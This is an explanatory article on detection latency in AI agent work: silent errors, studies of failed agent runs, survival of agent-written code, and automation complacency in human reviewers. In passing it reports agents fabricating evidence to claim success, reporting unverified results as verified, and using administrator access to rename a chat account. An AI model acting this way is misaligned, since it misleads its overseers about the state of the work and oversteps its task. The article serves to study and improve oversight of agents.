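# Designing delegated AI work so that mistakes surface quickly

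## What it means for a mistake to surface

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over several steps, usually a language model connected to tools such as files, a web browser or a code runner. A run is one attempt by an agent at a task, including every step from the instruction to the final result. People delegate programming, data entry, research and correspondence to agents and often look only at the final results, some of which are wrong. The harm a wrong result does depends partly on its detection latency, the time from when the agent makes an error until someone or something able to act on it recognises it. Computer engineers had worked out most of the vocabulary for this subject by the early 2000s, and psychologists had started studying people who supervise automatic equipment before then.

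Meiklejohn (2026), a distributed systems researcher, describes in *The Show Is Happening Right Now and Nothing Works* building a social app for concert-goers with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Meiklejohn had asked the agent to look up the latitude and longitude of every venue, and the job appeared to be finished. A background program in the app checked the scheduled shows once a minute and switched each one to "live" at its start time, which sent out notifications and opened a chat. The program skipped any show without coordinates and gave no warning. On 2 April 2026 a concert began and the app did not react. The search for the reason, described in *The Feature That Has Never Worked* (2026), turned up 204 scheduled shows, out of 684, that had no coordinates because the lookup job had failed without any message. That evening's concert did have coordinates, so the old error was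 found only because something else had broken.

### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions. A failure occurs when the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the established or supposed cause of the error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same terms to agent runs. In the concert app, the fault is whatever made the geocoding job miss venues, the error is the set of blank coordinates, and a failure occurs each time one of those shows starts and the app still lists it as "scheduled". Many errors never cause a failure. Avižienis and colleagues point out that the system may never need the incorrect state, or may overwrite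 it before using it.

A visible failure produces a sign that something went wrong, such as a warning, error message, crash or failed test, whereas a silent error produces no such sign and its result looks correct. (The older literature uses "silent failure" for a system that delivers nothing at all, which is almost the opposite.) *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in the services that run language models, similarly distinguishes loud failures from silent ones. A loud failure returns an error code or triggers an alert, while a silent one returns a success code and passes every health check even though the service has, for example, dropped part of the conversation. Engineers repair loud failures because monitoring catches them, but silent ones rarely reach the bug tracker, so a count of agent mistakes based on logs and bug reports will be too low.

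Agents are also worse at catching silent errors than visible failures. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents treated an explicit error from a tool as a problem in 91.3% of 936 trials. When the tool instead returned a plausible but wrong value, they did so in 58.8% of 374 trials. Even that figure overstates how well they can tell wrong values from correct ones, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the tool call had worked.

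A visible failure can become a silent error on its way to the user. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal-assistant system whose nightly job collected notes and asked a language model to find themes in them. A logging bug put the text of error messages where the notes belonged. The model produced a confident analysis of a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest, and every automatic test passed.

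Silent errors differ in error legibility, meaning how easily a checker can see from the work itself that it is wrong, and where. The blank coordinates were quite legible, because anyone who opened the table and counted would have found them. The invented crisis was much less legible, because a reader needed to know something from outside the digest to spot it. In programming, legibility depends heavily on the diff, a display of what an edit changes in a file. Reviewers usually read diffs inside a pull request, a set of code changes submitted for review before it joins the main version. Security technologist Bruce Schneier (2025) reports in *LLM Coding Integrity Breach* that a language model moved a block of code from one file to another and changed a single word, "break", to "continue". The change turned an error-logging statement into an infinite loop and crashed the system. An ordinary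 diff shows moved code as one block deleted and another added, so the changed word sits among many lines that a reviewer expects to be old.

### Three parts of detection latency

Detection latency has three parts. The first runs from the error until some sign of it exists, the second until someone notices the sign, and the third until they understand what is wrong.

How long a mistake stays hidden can decide whether a run is recoverable. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents that work through a command line and marked three moments in each failed run: the decisive error, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first observable sign. In their example run, these came at steps 4, 7 and 14. When a checking step exposed the error, the agent had been building on it for ten steps, seven of them after the point of no recovery.

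Sometimes evidence of a mistake appears early and nobody uses it. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague and waited. Two of the observations the agent received contained evidence of the mix-up, but for the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The first part of the latency, before the evidence appeared, was short, but the second, before anyone used that evidence, had not finished when the run ended.

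The third part begins when somebody has an alarm but no explanation. In Wu's system, an evening digest failed two days running with the message "502: Bad Gateway" because a backup model provider's free quota had run out. The provider's response included that cause, but each of three software layers passed on less of the detail, and the final alert contained nothing a person could act on. A failed backup in the same system took weeks to diagnose, partly because the operating system was also blocking the diagnostic tools, which returned empty output that the records listed as normal.

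Different designs shorten different parts of the delay. Tests, database rules and an agent's own admission of doubt can create a sign sooner. A rule that rejected any scheduled show without coordinates would have produced one as soon as the geocoding error occurred. Alerts, scheduled reviews and approval prompts (pauses in which the agent asks a person to allow a specific action) put a sign in front of someone, though people tend to check less closely when a system is usually right. Small diffs, action logs and error messages that preserve the original cause make it faster to trace a sign to its cause. Shortening one part does not automatically shorten the next. For example, a test suite that prints three hundred warnings creates signs immediately but makes the important one harder to notice. The ability to undo an action shortens none of the three parts, but it can limit the harm when a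 mistake is discovered late.

### What an unnoticed hour costs

A simple model puts a price on the delay:

expected cost = number of errors × (fixed repair cost + harm per hour × hours unnoticed)

A hypothetical office delegates 500 tasks a week to agents. The agents get 2% of them wrong, or ten a week. Each error costs $100 to repair and does $20 of harm for every hour it goes unnoticed.

| Situation | Errors per week | Hours unnoticed | Cost per error | Weekly cost |
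|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 72 | $1,540 | $15,400 |
| Half the error rate | 5 | 72 | $1,540 | $7,700 |
| Faster discovery | 10 | 4 | $180 | $1,800 |
| Both | 5 | 4 | $180 | $900 |

Halving the error rate is usually hard, and in this office it saves less than finding the same errors on the day they occur. Cutting the delay from 72 hours to 33.5 would save as much as halving the error rate. But once errors surface in less than five hours, which is the repair cost divided by the hourly harm, halving their number saves more than removing the remaining delay. Real systems may be far from that point, as Wu estimates that for silent failures detection took ten to a hundred times as long as repair.

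The hours in the formula must be an average, which a few very late discoveries can dominate. Suppose the office finds nine of its ten errors within four hours and the tenth after 60 days, the longest delay in Wu's record. The first nine cost $1,620 in total, and the tenth costs $28,900. A manager who looked only at the typical error would see a four-hour delay and think all was well, even though the office was paying about twice what it paid at the starting point.

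The model leaves out harm that comes all at once. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists financial transactions, deleted data and sent messages among the actions an agent cannot undo. If an agent sends a confidential email to the wrong address, most of the harm is done by the time anyone could notice, so the useful time to catch an error in actions like these is before the agent acts. Harm can also grow unevenly, staying near zero until someone relies on the result and then jumping.

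The formula leaves out the cost of checking. The faster discovery in the table saves $13,600 a week, or $27.20 for each of the 500 tasks. If it requires a person whose time costs $60 an hour to read every result, the saving is gone after about 27 minutes per task. Partnership on AI warns that automatic monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents, and that a poorly tuned monitor may overwhelm the people who receive its alerts.

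### Do late fixes cost more?

The model treats the repair cost as fixed. Many software engineers would object, citing the well-known rule in their field that an error costs far more to fix the later it is found. The rule is plausible, because one wrong sentence in a specification can lead to hundreds of lines of code, along with tests and manuals, that all need changing.

In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016), Menzies, Nichols and colleagues looked for the evidence and found that nearly every citation led back to Barry Boehm's book *Software Engineering Economics* (1981) and related work. That work drew on large projects of the 1970s and put the increase at up to a hundredfold before delivery. Engineers from Toshiba and IBM later reported ratios of 1:137 and 1:117 between fixing errors early in large projects and fixing them after delivery, but did not give the underlying data.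 By contrast, NASA's Johnson centre found that certain non-critical defects took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late.

They then analysed 171 projects from 2006 to 2014, in which developers had logged when each defect entered the work, when it was removed and how long the removal took. Errors in the requirements took a median of 13 minutes to resolve during requirements review and 24 minutes during system testing. Errors in the code took 10 minutes in code review and 16 in acceptance testing. Only one difference was statistically significant, a threefold rise in resolution time for planning errors that lasted until unit testing. The slowest tenth of requirements fixes went from at least 42 minutes to at least 126, which is a real burden if it is not chance, but far less than a hundredfold increase.

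These results come from mostly small, short projects that all followed one development process, with personal and group reviews built into each stage. They also cover only the period up to delivery, while the Toshiba and IBM ratios concern what happens afterwards. The old rule may therefore well hold for some large systems in use, but it is not safe to treat it as a general law, and the case for finding agents' mistakes quickly should not rest on it.

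Menzies and colleagues measured the effort of repair, but most of the harm in the invented office builds up while nobody is repairing anything. The concert app shows that harm can grow even when repair takes little extra work. Over several weeks, overlapping database changes had left 288 duplicate shows in the app. Meiklejohn removed them with a single script, which would have been about as much work for twenty. Meanwhile, the app had switched a duplicate to "live" in place of the real concert, and the people who had signed up for the real one got no notification. Agents may change how quickly later work builds on an early error. An agent can write in an afternoon the hundreds of dependent lines that once took a team weeks, so the number of hours an error goes unnoticed is then a poor guide to how much needs redoing.

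Someone who delegates work therefore has to choose whether the agent should flag its uncertainty, leave its changes in a form that people can review, or prefer reversible actions. Partnership on AI says the amount of detection an agent needs depends on the stakes and reversibility of its actions and on its tools and memory. In the geocoding job, a flag would have helped only if the agent had detected that venues were missing. A list of venues and their coordinates, including the blanks, would have exposed the gap to anyone who read it. Reversibility would have added little, since the blanks were easy to fill in and nobody could go back and send the notifications on time.

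## How long agent mistakes stay hidden

Researchers have used two methods to measure how long agent mistakes stay hidden. Some read the log of a run step by step and mark where the error entered and where a sign of it first appeared. Others examine finished work, such as published code, and measure how long its errors have lasted. Logs give more exact times, but they end with the run, and an error can go unnoticed for weeks after that.

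### Within a run

Zhao and colleagues gathered 1,794 runs on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent solves tasks by typing commands and tests check the final result. The runs used seven models from 2025, since overtaken by newer ones, in three agent programs, and 1,184 of the runs failed. A language model drafted the labels for each run, then two people independently read the whole run and settled every label. They agreed well, with Cohen's kappa ranging from 0.78 to 0.94 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

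Half of the failed runs contained their decisive error by step 7. The median point of no recovery came at about step 12 and the median first sign of the error at about step 16, while the median failed run lasted 27 steps. The step-16 figure leaves out runs that never produced a sign, so it understates the typical wait. The gap between steps 7 and 12 also overstates the usual window for rescue, which runs from the decisive error to the point of no recovery. When Zhao and colleagues measured that window run by run, its median length was one step, and 39% of runs had no window. "No recovery" means only that the agent did not recover, because nobody tested whether it could have.

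In one of these runs, the agent had to build a website inside a repository, a folder whose history a version-control program tracks. At step 2 it ran a command to move into that folder. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. By step 6 the agent had settled on the wrong folder, and it wrote every page there. The first error message appeared at step 23, when the agent tried to save the finished site and the version-control program couldn't find a repository. A short command to print the current folder's name after step 2 would have exposed the mistake.

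False assumptions like this one caused 30.7% of the decisive errors, more than any other type of mistake. They are hard to spot in the log because everything the agent does afterwards is consistent with them, and its work, such as each page of the website, may otherwise be good.

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a different kind of work. They examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents, 88 of them from Who&When, a public collection in which the agents mostly answer research questions. In those 88 runs, the error occurred a median of 18% of the way through, and the median gap between the error and its symptom was 67% of the run. The median gap was only 5.5 steps because many of the runs were short, but the mean was 17.9 steps and the longest was 126. A fabricated fact typically reached the final output after 5 steps, and a misread observation after 8.5.

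In this study, the symptom is the step at which the team delivers its wrong result or the run ends. The 0.67 therefore measures how long the error could spread within the run. If a user accepts the answer and discovers the problem a month later, the 0.67 does not include that month.

Claude, Anthropic's language model, did the annotation. A separate instance read each run in full and filled in 38 fields according to a written protocol, citing a specific step for every event. No person annotated the same runs under that protocol, so there is no direct measure of how often a human would agree. Who&When does include human labels for a related question, which step someone would have had to correct to avoid the failure. Claude placed the origin of the error within one step of the human label in 52 of the 88 runs. It chose an earlier step in 37 runs and a later one in 11. When it chose an earlier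 step, that step was usually a plan or list of facts that already contained the wrong assumption. Counting from the human labels would move the typical error later and shorten the gap, so the 0.18 depends partly on what counts as the start of the error.

The agent that renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" shows how a long gap can build up from ordinary steps. Wang and colleagues use this run as an illustration, and it is not one of the 95. The agent had logged into the company chat as an administrator, so it was able to open the user management page and change the name there instead of looking Turner up. It took about 17 of its 98 actions to get as far as sending the misdirected question, and it spent the rest waiting. The run ended after 22 minutes without the code, and the account still had the wrong name. None of these steps would cause an error in the chat software, since an administrator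 may rename an account and anyone may wait for a reply.

### Evidence that agents leave unused

Evidence of a mistake can be available before its symptoms appear. In 68 of the 95 failed runs (72%), the log contained something that contradicted the error before the failure, and in 32 of those the evidence was already there when the error first occurred. Agents acted on the evidence in 7 of the 68 runs. In 41, it was part of an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent mentioned it but carried on. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

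These numbers come only from failed runs, which limits what they can show about agents in general. The sample excludes any run in which an agent noticed a contradiction, corrected itself and completed the task. Wang and colleagues also report that agents tried to respond to the error in 34 runs and never fully removed it. That result is almost inevitable, because they selected failed runs and recorded in each one an error whose effects carried through to the failure.

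Zhao and colleagues also looked at successful runs and found that the agent recovered from at least one error in 71% of them. Error signals appeared about equally often in successful runs (74%) and failed ones (72%), but agents responded to at least one signal before recovery became impossible in 92% of the successful runs, compared with 37% of the failed ones. Agents therefore at least sometimes use evidence against their own work. The comparison does not prove that responding caused the success, since a signal may be easier to interpret when the task is easy.

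Zhao and colleagues also tested whether an outside observer could do better. They gave another language model the opening part of 600 runs, cut off at various points, and asked whether each run had already passed the point of no recovery. This monitor's positive answers were right 82% of the time, but it recognised only 18.2% of the runs that had passed that point when given just the name of the task, and 28.8% when also given the requirements. It flagged fewer than 9% of failures in advance. The requirements helped most where the agent had ignored one of them, raising the share that the monitor caught from 3% to 22%. An agent that leaves out a required feature may do everything else normally, so its log is hard to interpret for a checker who does not know what the user asked for.

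An agent's actions late in a failing run can make the mistake harder to find. Only 18% of the failed runs ended soon after the point of no recovery. In the others, the agent kept working, often repairing something that had not caused the failure. In 26% of failed runs, the agent used fabricated evidence to claim success, and 84% of these fabrications began at or after the point of no recovery. A user who reads only the final message of such a run will miss the error, even if the log contains many visible failures.

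The software around an agent can also hide a failure. In 26 of the 58 Who&When runs by a system called Magentic-One, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent with an error code. In 25 of these runs, the program running the experiment then printed a "final answer" that no agent had written.

### After delivery

Few organisations publish how long their agents' mistakes lasted. Wu published these durations for the personal-assistant system that made up the Hugging Face crisis. The system ran about 40 scheduled jobs for one operator, with 4,286 unit tests (automatic tests of individual pieces of code) and 827 further checks. Wu investigated 22 incidents between 9 April and 2 June 2026 in which the system was failing but every automatic indicator stayed green. The incidents lasted from 13 hours to 60 days.

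The 13-hour incident began when the agent saved notes in a file called HEARTBEAT.md. The surrounding software reserved that name for a control file, and any text in it served as an instruction to the model to answer with a fixed acknowledgement when nothing needed attention. Another component deleted the acknowledgement before sending, as designed, so the user's messages got no reply for 13 hours.

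The 60-day incident was the failed backup that took longer to diagnose because diagnostic tools were blocked. The 60 days include the time spent ruling out six wrong explanations, so they measure how long it took to understand the problem as well as to notice it. Other problems stayed hidden for a long time because the work never started. One daily analysis job was written, tested and registered, but nobody had added it to the computer's schedule. A job that doesn't run leaves no log to check for errors. According to Wu, ordinary code bugs were found quickly because the next test or run exposed them, while the long-lived failures were between components, where no test ran.

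A person found about 70% of the silent failures by looking at the output as a user would. Typical clues were a digest that seemed shallow or an analysis that had not arrived. Wu eventually set aside half an hour a week for this reading, with no programming allowed. The 70% figure comes from one system with an unusually attentive operator. It is also a poor measure of the value of tests, because errors that tests caught never became silent failures and so weren't counted.

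Wu reviewed whether the other automatic checks in place before each of the first 15 incidents could have caught it. The checks could have fully caught none of the incidents and would have given a partial warning of two. In 12 cases, the failure involved something that no check had covered. For 13 of the 15 incidents, checks added afterwards would have blocked at least half of failures of the same type. A large set of checks can therefore prevent old mistakes from returning and still leave a new one hidden for weeks.

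Four of the 22 incidents are what Wu calls "fail-plausible", in which an error message, stray alert or unlabelled background material gets into the system's data and the system produces a fluent, false account. The invented crisis started when one malformed character in some collected text cut a request short and produced error messages, which the logging bug passed on as notes. The main repair was to send log messages to a different channel.

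In another incident, the system stored an automatic alert in the chat history as if it were a normal message. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied that it had received a follow-up task and told the user to change the computer's disk permissions. In a third, the model had a list of research papers as background for an evening digest. It concluded from the list that the user's project must have been released, and announced the release in the digest.

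Errors of this type are hard to notice because they lack the usual clues, such as a missing digest or one full of error codes. A well-written digest that arrives on schedule suggests that everything is working. A simple script can also cause such errors. In the fourth incident, a call to the language model failed, and a script filled a weekly review with leftover headings, then recorded that a model had written it. The review looked normal enough to pass casual inspection for weeks.

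### Public incidents and published code

Wu could inspect every part of one system, while Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) coded 695 incidents from two public databases for *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*. They classified 152 of the incidents (22%) as errors that nobody noticed until they had affected later actions or people. In one, the consultancy Deloitte charged an Australian government department A$440,000 for a report that contained invented academic references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. An academic outside the firm identified the errors after publication. In another, the agent for Lovable, a service that builds apps from written descriptions, reversed the logic of a login check so that it admitted the people it should have blocked. More than 170 apps went live with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records.

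In 114 of the 152 cases, a person took part in each of the agent's contributions. These were 25% of all incidents in that group. In the other 38, the agent worked on its own between points of human involvement, and these were 16% of that group's incidents. The lower share is not evidence that people notice the errors of independent agents sooner, because an incident enters these databases only after it has been discovered and publicly reported, and either step may be less likely when nobody is watching the agent. Wang, Zhu and colleagues warn that their counts describe the public record, not how often each failure occurs.

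The 22% figure also doesn't include durations, so we can't tell from it whether the errors lasted hours or years. Wu recommends that every incident report state how long the failure stayed hidden and who noticed it.

Public code repositories keep better records of when changes were made. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) examined 302,579 commits (saved sets of changes) marked as coming from one of five AI coding tools. They ran automatic code checkers on the files before and after each commit to find the problems it introduced, then looked for those problems in the latest version of each project. Of the 464,900 problems they could track, 105,364 were still there.

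| Time since the commit | Issues followed | Still present | Share still present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 242,793 | 51,672 | 21.3% |
| 3–6 months | 111,551 | 31,492 | 28.2% |
| 6–9 months | 89,135 | 17,307 | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 21,421 | 4,893 | 22.8% |
| All | 464,900 | 105,364 | 22.7% |

The table shows no decline in surviving issues from the newest group to the oldest, although there should be one if people kept finding and removing these issues at a steady rate. Perhaps developers fix what they notice in the first few weeks and then leave the rest. But the groups may also differ in their tools and projects, and Liu and colleagues checked whether each issue survived at only one date, so the table is not enough to establish the reason.

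Most of the issues are also fairly minor. Code smells, such as unused variables, make a program harder to maintain without necessarily breaking it, and they account for 89.3% of the issues the tools introduced. But some smells make other mistakes harder to detect. The most common smell, with 41,374 cases, is code that catches every kind of error indiscriminately. If the code then does nothing with those errors, failures that would have been visible go unnoticed. Claude Code added code like this to ArchiveBox, a web-archiving program, which meant that any failure to load a certain data file would go unreported. The project fixed it within hours.

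Correctness issues make up 6.0% of the total, and most of them are references to a variable that does not exist. The agent Devin introduced one into Firecrawl, a tool for collecting web pages, where it stayed for 42 days. That mistake causes an obvious crash, but only when someone runs the affected line. Another Devin commit, from December 2024, added a web request without a time limit, which can leave a program waiting forever. The request was still in the latest version when Liu and colleagues checked.

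The 22.7% does not measure how many mistakes remain unnoticed. Anyone could have found these issues by running the same checkers on the day of the commit, and some developers may know about an issue and consider it harmless. Conversely, Liu and colleagues count an issue as resolved when someone deletes or rewrites the whole file, even if nobody saw the problem. Their method also makes errors. When they checked 99 issues by hand, about 86% were real, and the method had judged correctly whether the issue survived in about 85% of cases. They had no reliable set of purely human commits for comparison, so the result does not show that AI tools leave more problems behind than people do.

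### When observation ends too early

A study can greatly underestimate how long errors stay hidden if it counts only the ones people found before it ended. Suppose agents make 100 errors on the same day. People find 60 of them after one day each, and the other 40 are still hidden when the study ends 30 days later. The average delay is one day for the errors people found, but at least 12.6 days for all 100, because each of the remaining 40 has already been hidden for 30 days.

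Statisticians call the 40 cases right-censored, which means that their starting time is known and their end lies somewhere beyond the period of observation. Survival analysis is a set of methods for such data. The most common, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, calculates the share of cases that last beyond time *t* as

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

with one factor for each time up to *t* at which something ends. Here *d* is the number of cases that end at that time, and *n* is the number still under observation just before it. Imagine 100 lines of new code. Twenty of them change on day 30. Another 40 are so recent that nobody can follow them any further, which leaves 40, and 10 of those change on day 60. The estimated share of lines that last beyond day 60 is 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%. Simply counting unchanged lines would give 70%, because it treats the 40 recent lines as if they had already survived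 the full 60 days.

The calculation needs a complete list of cases, including the unfinished ones. Repositories provide one for lines of code because they record when each line was added, but nobody has such a list for mistakes. In the example with 100 errors, a real researcher would know about the 60 but not that the other 40 existed.

Wu acknowledges that failures still hidden at the end of the study are missing and calls the durations right-censored. The problem is worse than that term implies, because right-censored data would include those failures as unfinished cases, and this data omits them. The system had been running only since early March 2026, so by 2 June no failure could have lasted much more than three months. Planted errors avoid the problems of missing failures and unknown starting times, because the person who plants them knows how many there are and when each one went in.

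### Does agent code last longer than human code?

Because lines of code are easy to track, several research teams have judged the quality of agents' code by how long it survives. They expect people to have to change poor code soon after it is added to a project. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 pull requests in 215 open-source projects, about half of them by agents. They tracked each line until someone changed it or 2025 ended, which left at least five months for a change to appear.

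Agent lines lasted slightly longer. By the end, 28.0% of them had changed, compared with 34.5% of human lines. Overall, an unchanged agent line was about 17% less likely to change at any given moment than an unchanged human line in the same project (hazard ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.93). The two did not differ in the first two weeks (hazard ratio 1.01), but after 90 days the ratio was 0.65.

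Code may stay unchanged because it works or because nobody has found its defects yet. Rahman and colleagues looked for signs of hidden defects by classifying the commits that eventually changed agent and human code. If defects in agent code were surfacing late, bug fixes should have made up a clearly larger share of the changes to it. The shares were close, at 35.6% for agent code and 32.5% for human code. This is mildly reassuring, but the test, like the original measurement, misses defects that nobody had found by the end of 2025.

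How researchers count changes can matter more than how long the study runs. Rahman and colleagues give the example of a project with 100 pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, all of which somebody reformats a week later, and the other 99 add ten lines each that never change. The share of code that has changed is 91% if every line counts equally, but 1% if every pull request does. Their own hazard ratio of 0.83 gives pull requests equal weight. When they weighted lines equally instead, it was 0.91, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.20, so the difference could easily have been chance.

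Other teams have reached conflicting results, some of which Rahman, Begoug and Shihab describe in their follow-up paper, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026). Popescu and colleagues found that human lines consistently outlasted those of all five agents they studied. Xia and Miller found that agent and human code changed at similar rates, but that agent code needed more repairs. To find out how much of the disagreement came from the methods, Rahman and colleagues analysed their own data in 88 ways. They varied, for instance, how they tracked lines that moved and whether they compared code within a project or across all projects.

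For agents that work under a developer's supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, the choice of method changed the size of the difference from human code but almost never its direction. For Devin, which takes on whole tasks by itself, the method determined whether a difference appeared. When Rahman and colleagues compared code across projects and treated every line as an independent observation, 15 of 22 analyses showed Devin's code changing sooner than human code. But lines in the same project often change together, as when one commit reformats a thousand of them. Once the analysis allowed for this, only 3 of the 22 still showed a difference, no more than when Rahman and colleagues shuffled the labels at random. None of the analyses found a difference within projects.

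The findings on why code was changed were just as sensitive to method. The earlier paper had sorted commits into bug fixes and other changes by searching their descriptions for keywords. Rahman and colleagues compared that method with 618 human labels. The keyword rules agreed only weakly with the human labels (kappa 0.38), while three language models did about as well as a second person would (0.69 to 0.72). A difference between the reasons people change Devin's code and the reasons they change human code appeared only with the keyword rules. The similarity between 35.6% and 32.5% also came from keyword rules, so it is weak evidence that agents' defects do not take longer to surface.

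## Why people miss errors in work that is usually right

A person found most of the silent failures in Wu's system by reading its output, but people generally look less closely at a system that is usually right. Psychologists studied this tendency in people who operate aircraft and other automatic equipment, and they call it complacency or automation bias. Complacency means checking an automated system less often or less closely than its error rate warrants. Automation bias means relying on the system's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. It can cause errors of omission, when a person does nothing because the system raised no alarm, or errors of commission, when a person follows wrong advice. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both and concluded that the two overlap and that attention plays a central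 part in each.

People usually delegate a task because they have something else to do, so checking the agent competes with that other work for their limited attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that an agent's user has to pursue their own goal while also approving actions, judging whether each step is right and foreseeing its consequences. The other work shows results, whereas most checks of a reliable system find nothing wrong. After enough of these checks, the next one looks like a waste of time, and the person skims or skips it. If the skipped work contained a silent error, they get no sign that they should have checked it.

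People can miss an automation error even when they are looking at the right part of the screen. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) describes eye-tracking studies in which operators who missed errors had looked less at the relevant display. But when other researchers moved that display to the centre of the screen, the complacency remained.

### The flight simulator experiments

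*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. In the study, 40 people flew a simulated aircraft on a PC for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft for system malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were detecting far fewer of its failures than people with the variable one.

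*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in more detail an experiment of this design with 24 adults. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions, of which the routine caught 14 at the high setting and nine at the low one. When it caught a malfunction, a red light came on and the computer fixed the problem. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice that the pointer on a gauge had drifted off centre.

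The two groups' detection rates did not differ significantly in the first block, but they did in all 11 that followed. Detection in the variable group passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the routine off. The constant group then improved but never caught up. Both groups had detected malfunctions well when they did the job by hand, so a difference in skill does not explain the result.

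Within the constant group, people whose routine missed seven malfunctions in every block did not detect a significantly larger share of those malfunctions than people whose routine missed two. To explain their results, the researchers draw on psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment, in which a person forms a fixed view of a device on first meeting it and every similar encounter strengthens that view. A routine that keeps changing prevents the view from becoming fixed.

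The experimenters had told participants that the routine was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it. But they had also told them to focus on steering and fuel, so participants may have neglected the routine partly because they were following instructions. The 1993 study therefore included a condition in which watching for malfunctions was the only task. Participants then detected malfunctions very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. A person who reviews an agent's finished work has an advantage over these operators, because a document does not disappear after ten seconds. The reviewer could wait until nothing else competes for attention, but people who delegate work to save time may rarely have that chance.

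Telling people to be careful does not solve the problem either. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both novices and experts, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. They also concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, which affects both individuals and teams. Their review predates language models, but it gives little reason to expect much from AI products' reminders to double-check answers. Mitchell and colleagues observe that these products give users almost no help with checking.

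### Rare errors are easier to miss

People are also more likely to miss something when it is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's breast screening service, spread over nine months so that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where cancers were common. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a news summary of the study, radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the later session.

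Perhaps people see less well when targets are rare, or perhaps they see equally well but want more evidence before they report anything. Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing yes-or-no decisions, separates the two. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well a person can tell targets from everything else. The criterion, *c*, measures how much evidence the person requires before saying "yes". In the usual version of the theory,

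share of targets caught = Φ(d′/2 − c)

share of false alarms = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Imagine a reviewer with a d′ of 2 who checks 1,000 results, 20 of them wrong.

| Criterion | Wrong results caught (of 20) | Correct results queried (of 980) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 155 |
| 0.8 | 12 | 35 |

When a reviewer adopts a higher criterion, and so needs stronger evidence before querying something, the share of errors missed rises from 16% to 42%, although the reviewer is just as able to recognise an error as before. The reviewer also makes 120 fewer pointless queries, which is why people drift towards the higher criterion when errors are rare.

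*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion, meaning how much evidence they needed before reporting a target, rose by 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Their sensitivity, meaning how well they could tell targets from non-targets, did not reliably change. Professionals did not reliably differ from novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts in criterion, which suggests publication bias, so the true shift may be smaller.

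People's criterion for reporting a target shifted more in experiments that told them after every decision whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. A developer who accepts an agent's change and then sees the program run gets similar confirmation, but it is false if the change contains a silent error.

People are also more likely to miss a particular kind of target when that kind is rare. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches by players of an airport-security game. Of the 78 kinds of illegal item in the game, 30 appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted these rare items in 27% of the cases where they appeared, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most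 Likely to Be Missed*. If the same holds for agents' work, a reviewer who is good at catching an agent's usual mistakes may still miss an unusual one.

Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that many misses are hasty responses, which people correct if given the chance. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most of the misses to wandering attention. A chance to reconsider would help with hasty responses but do little for someone whose attention had wandered. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) describes the tendency to miss rare targets as stubborn, since many attempts to reduce it have failed.

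These experiments only partly resemble code review. A gun in a suitcase is visible in the image, but a reviewer may have to work out what a program does before they can see an error in it.

### A coding agent with silent defects

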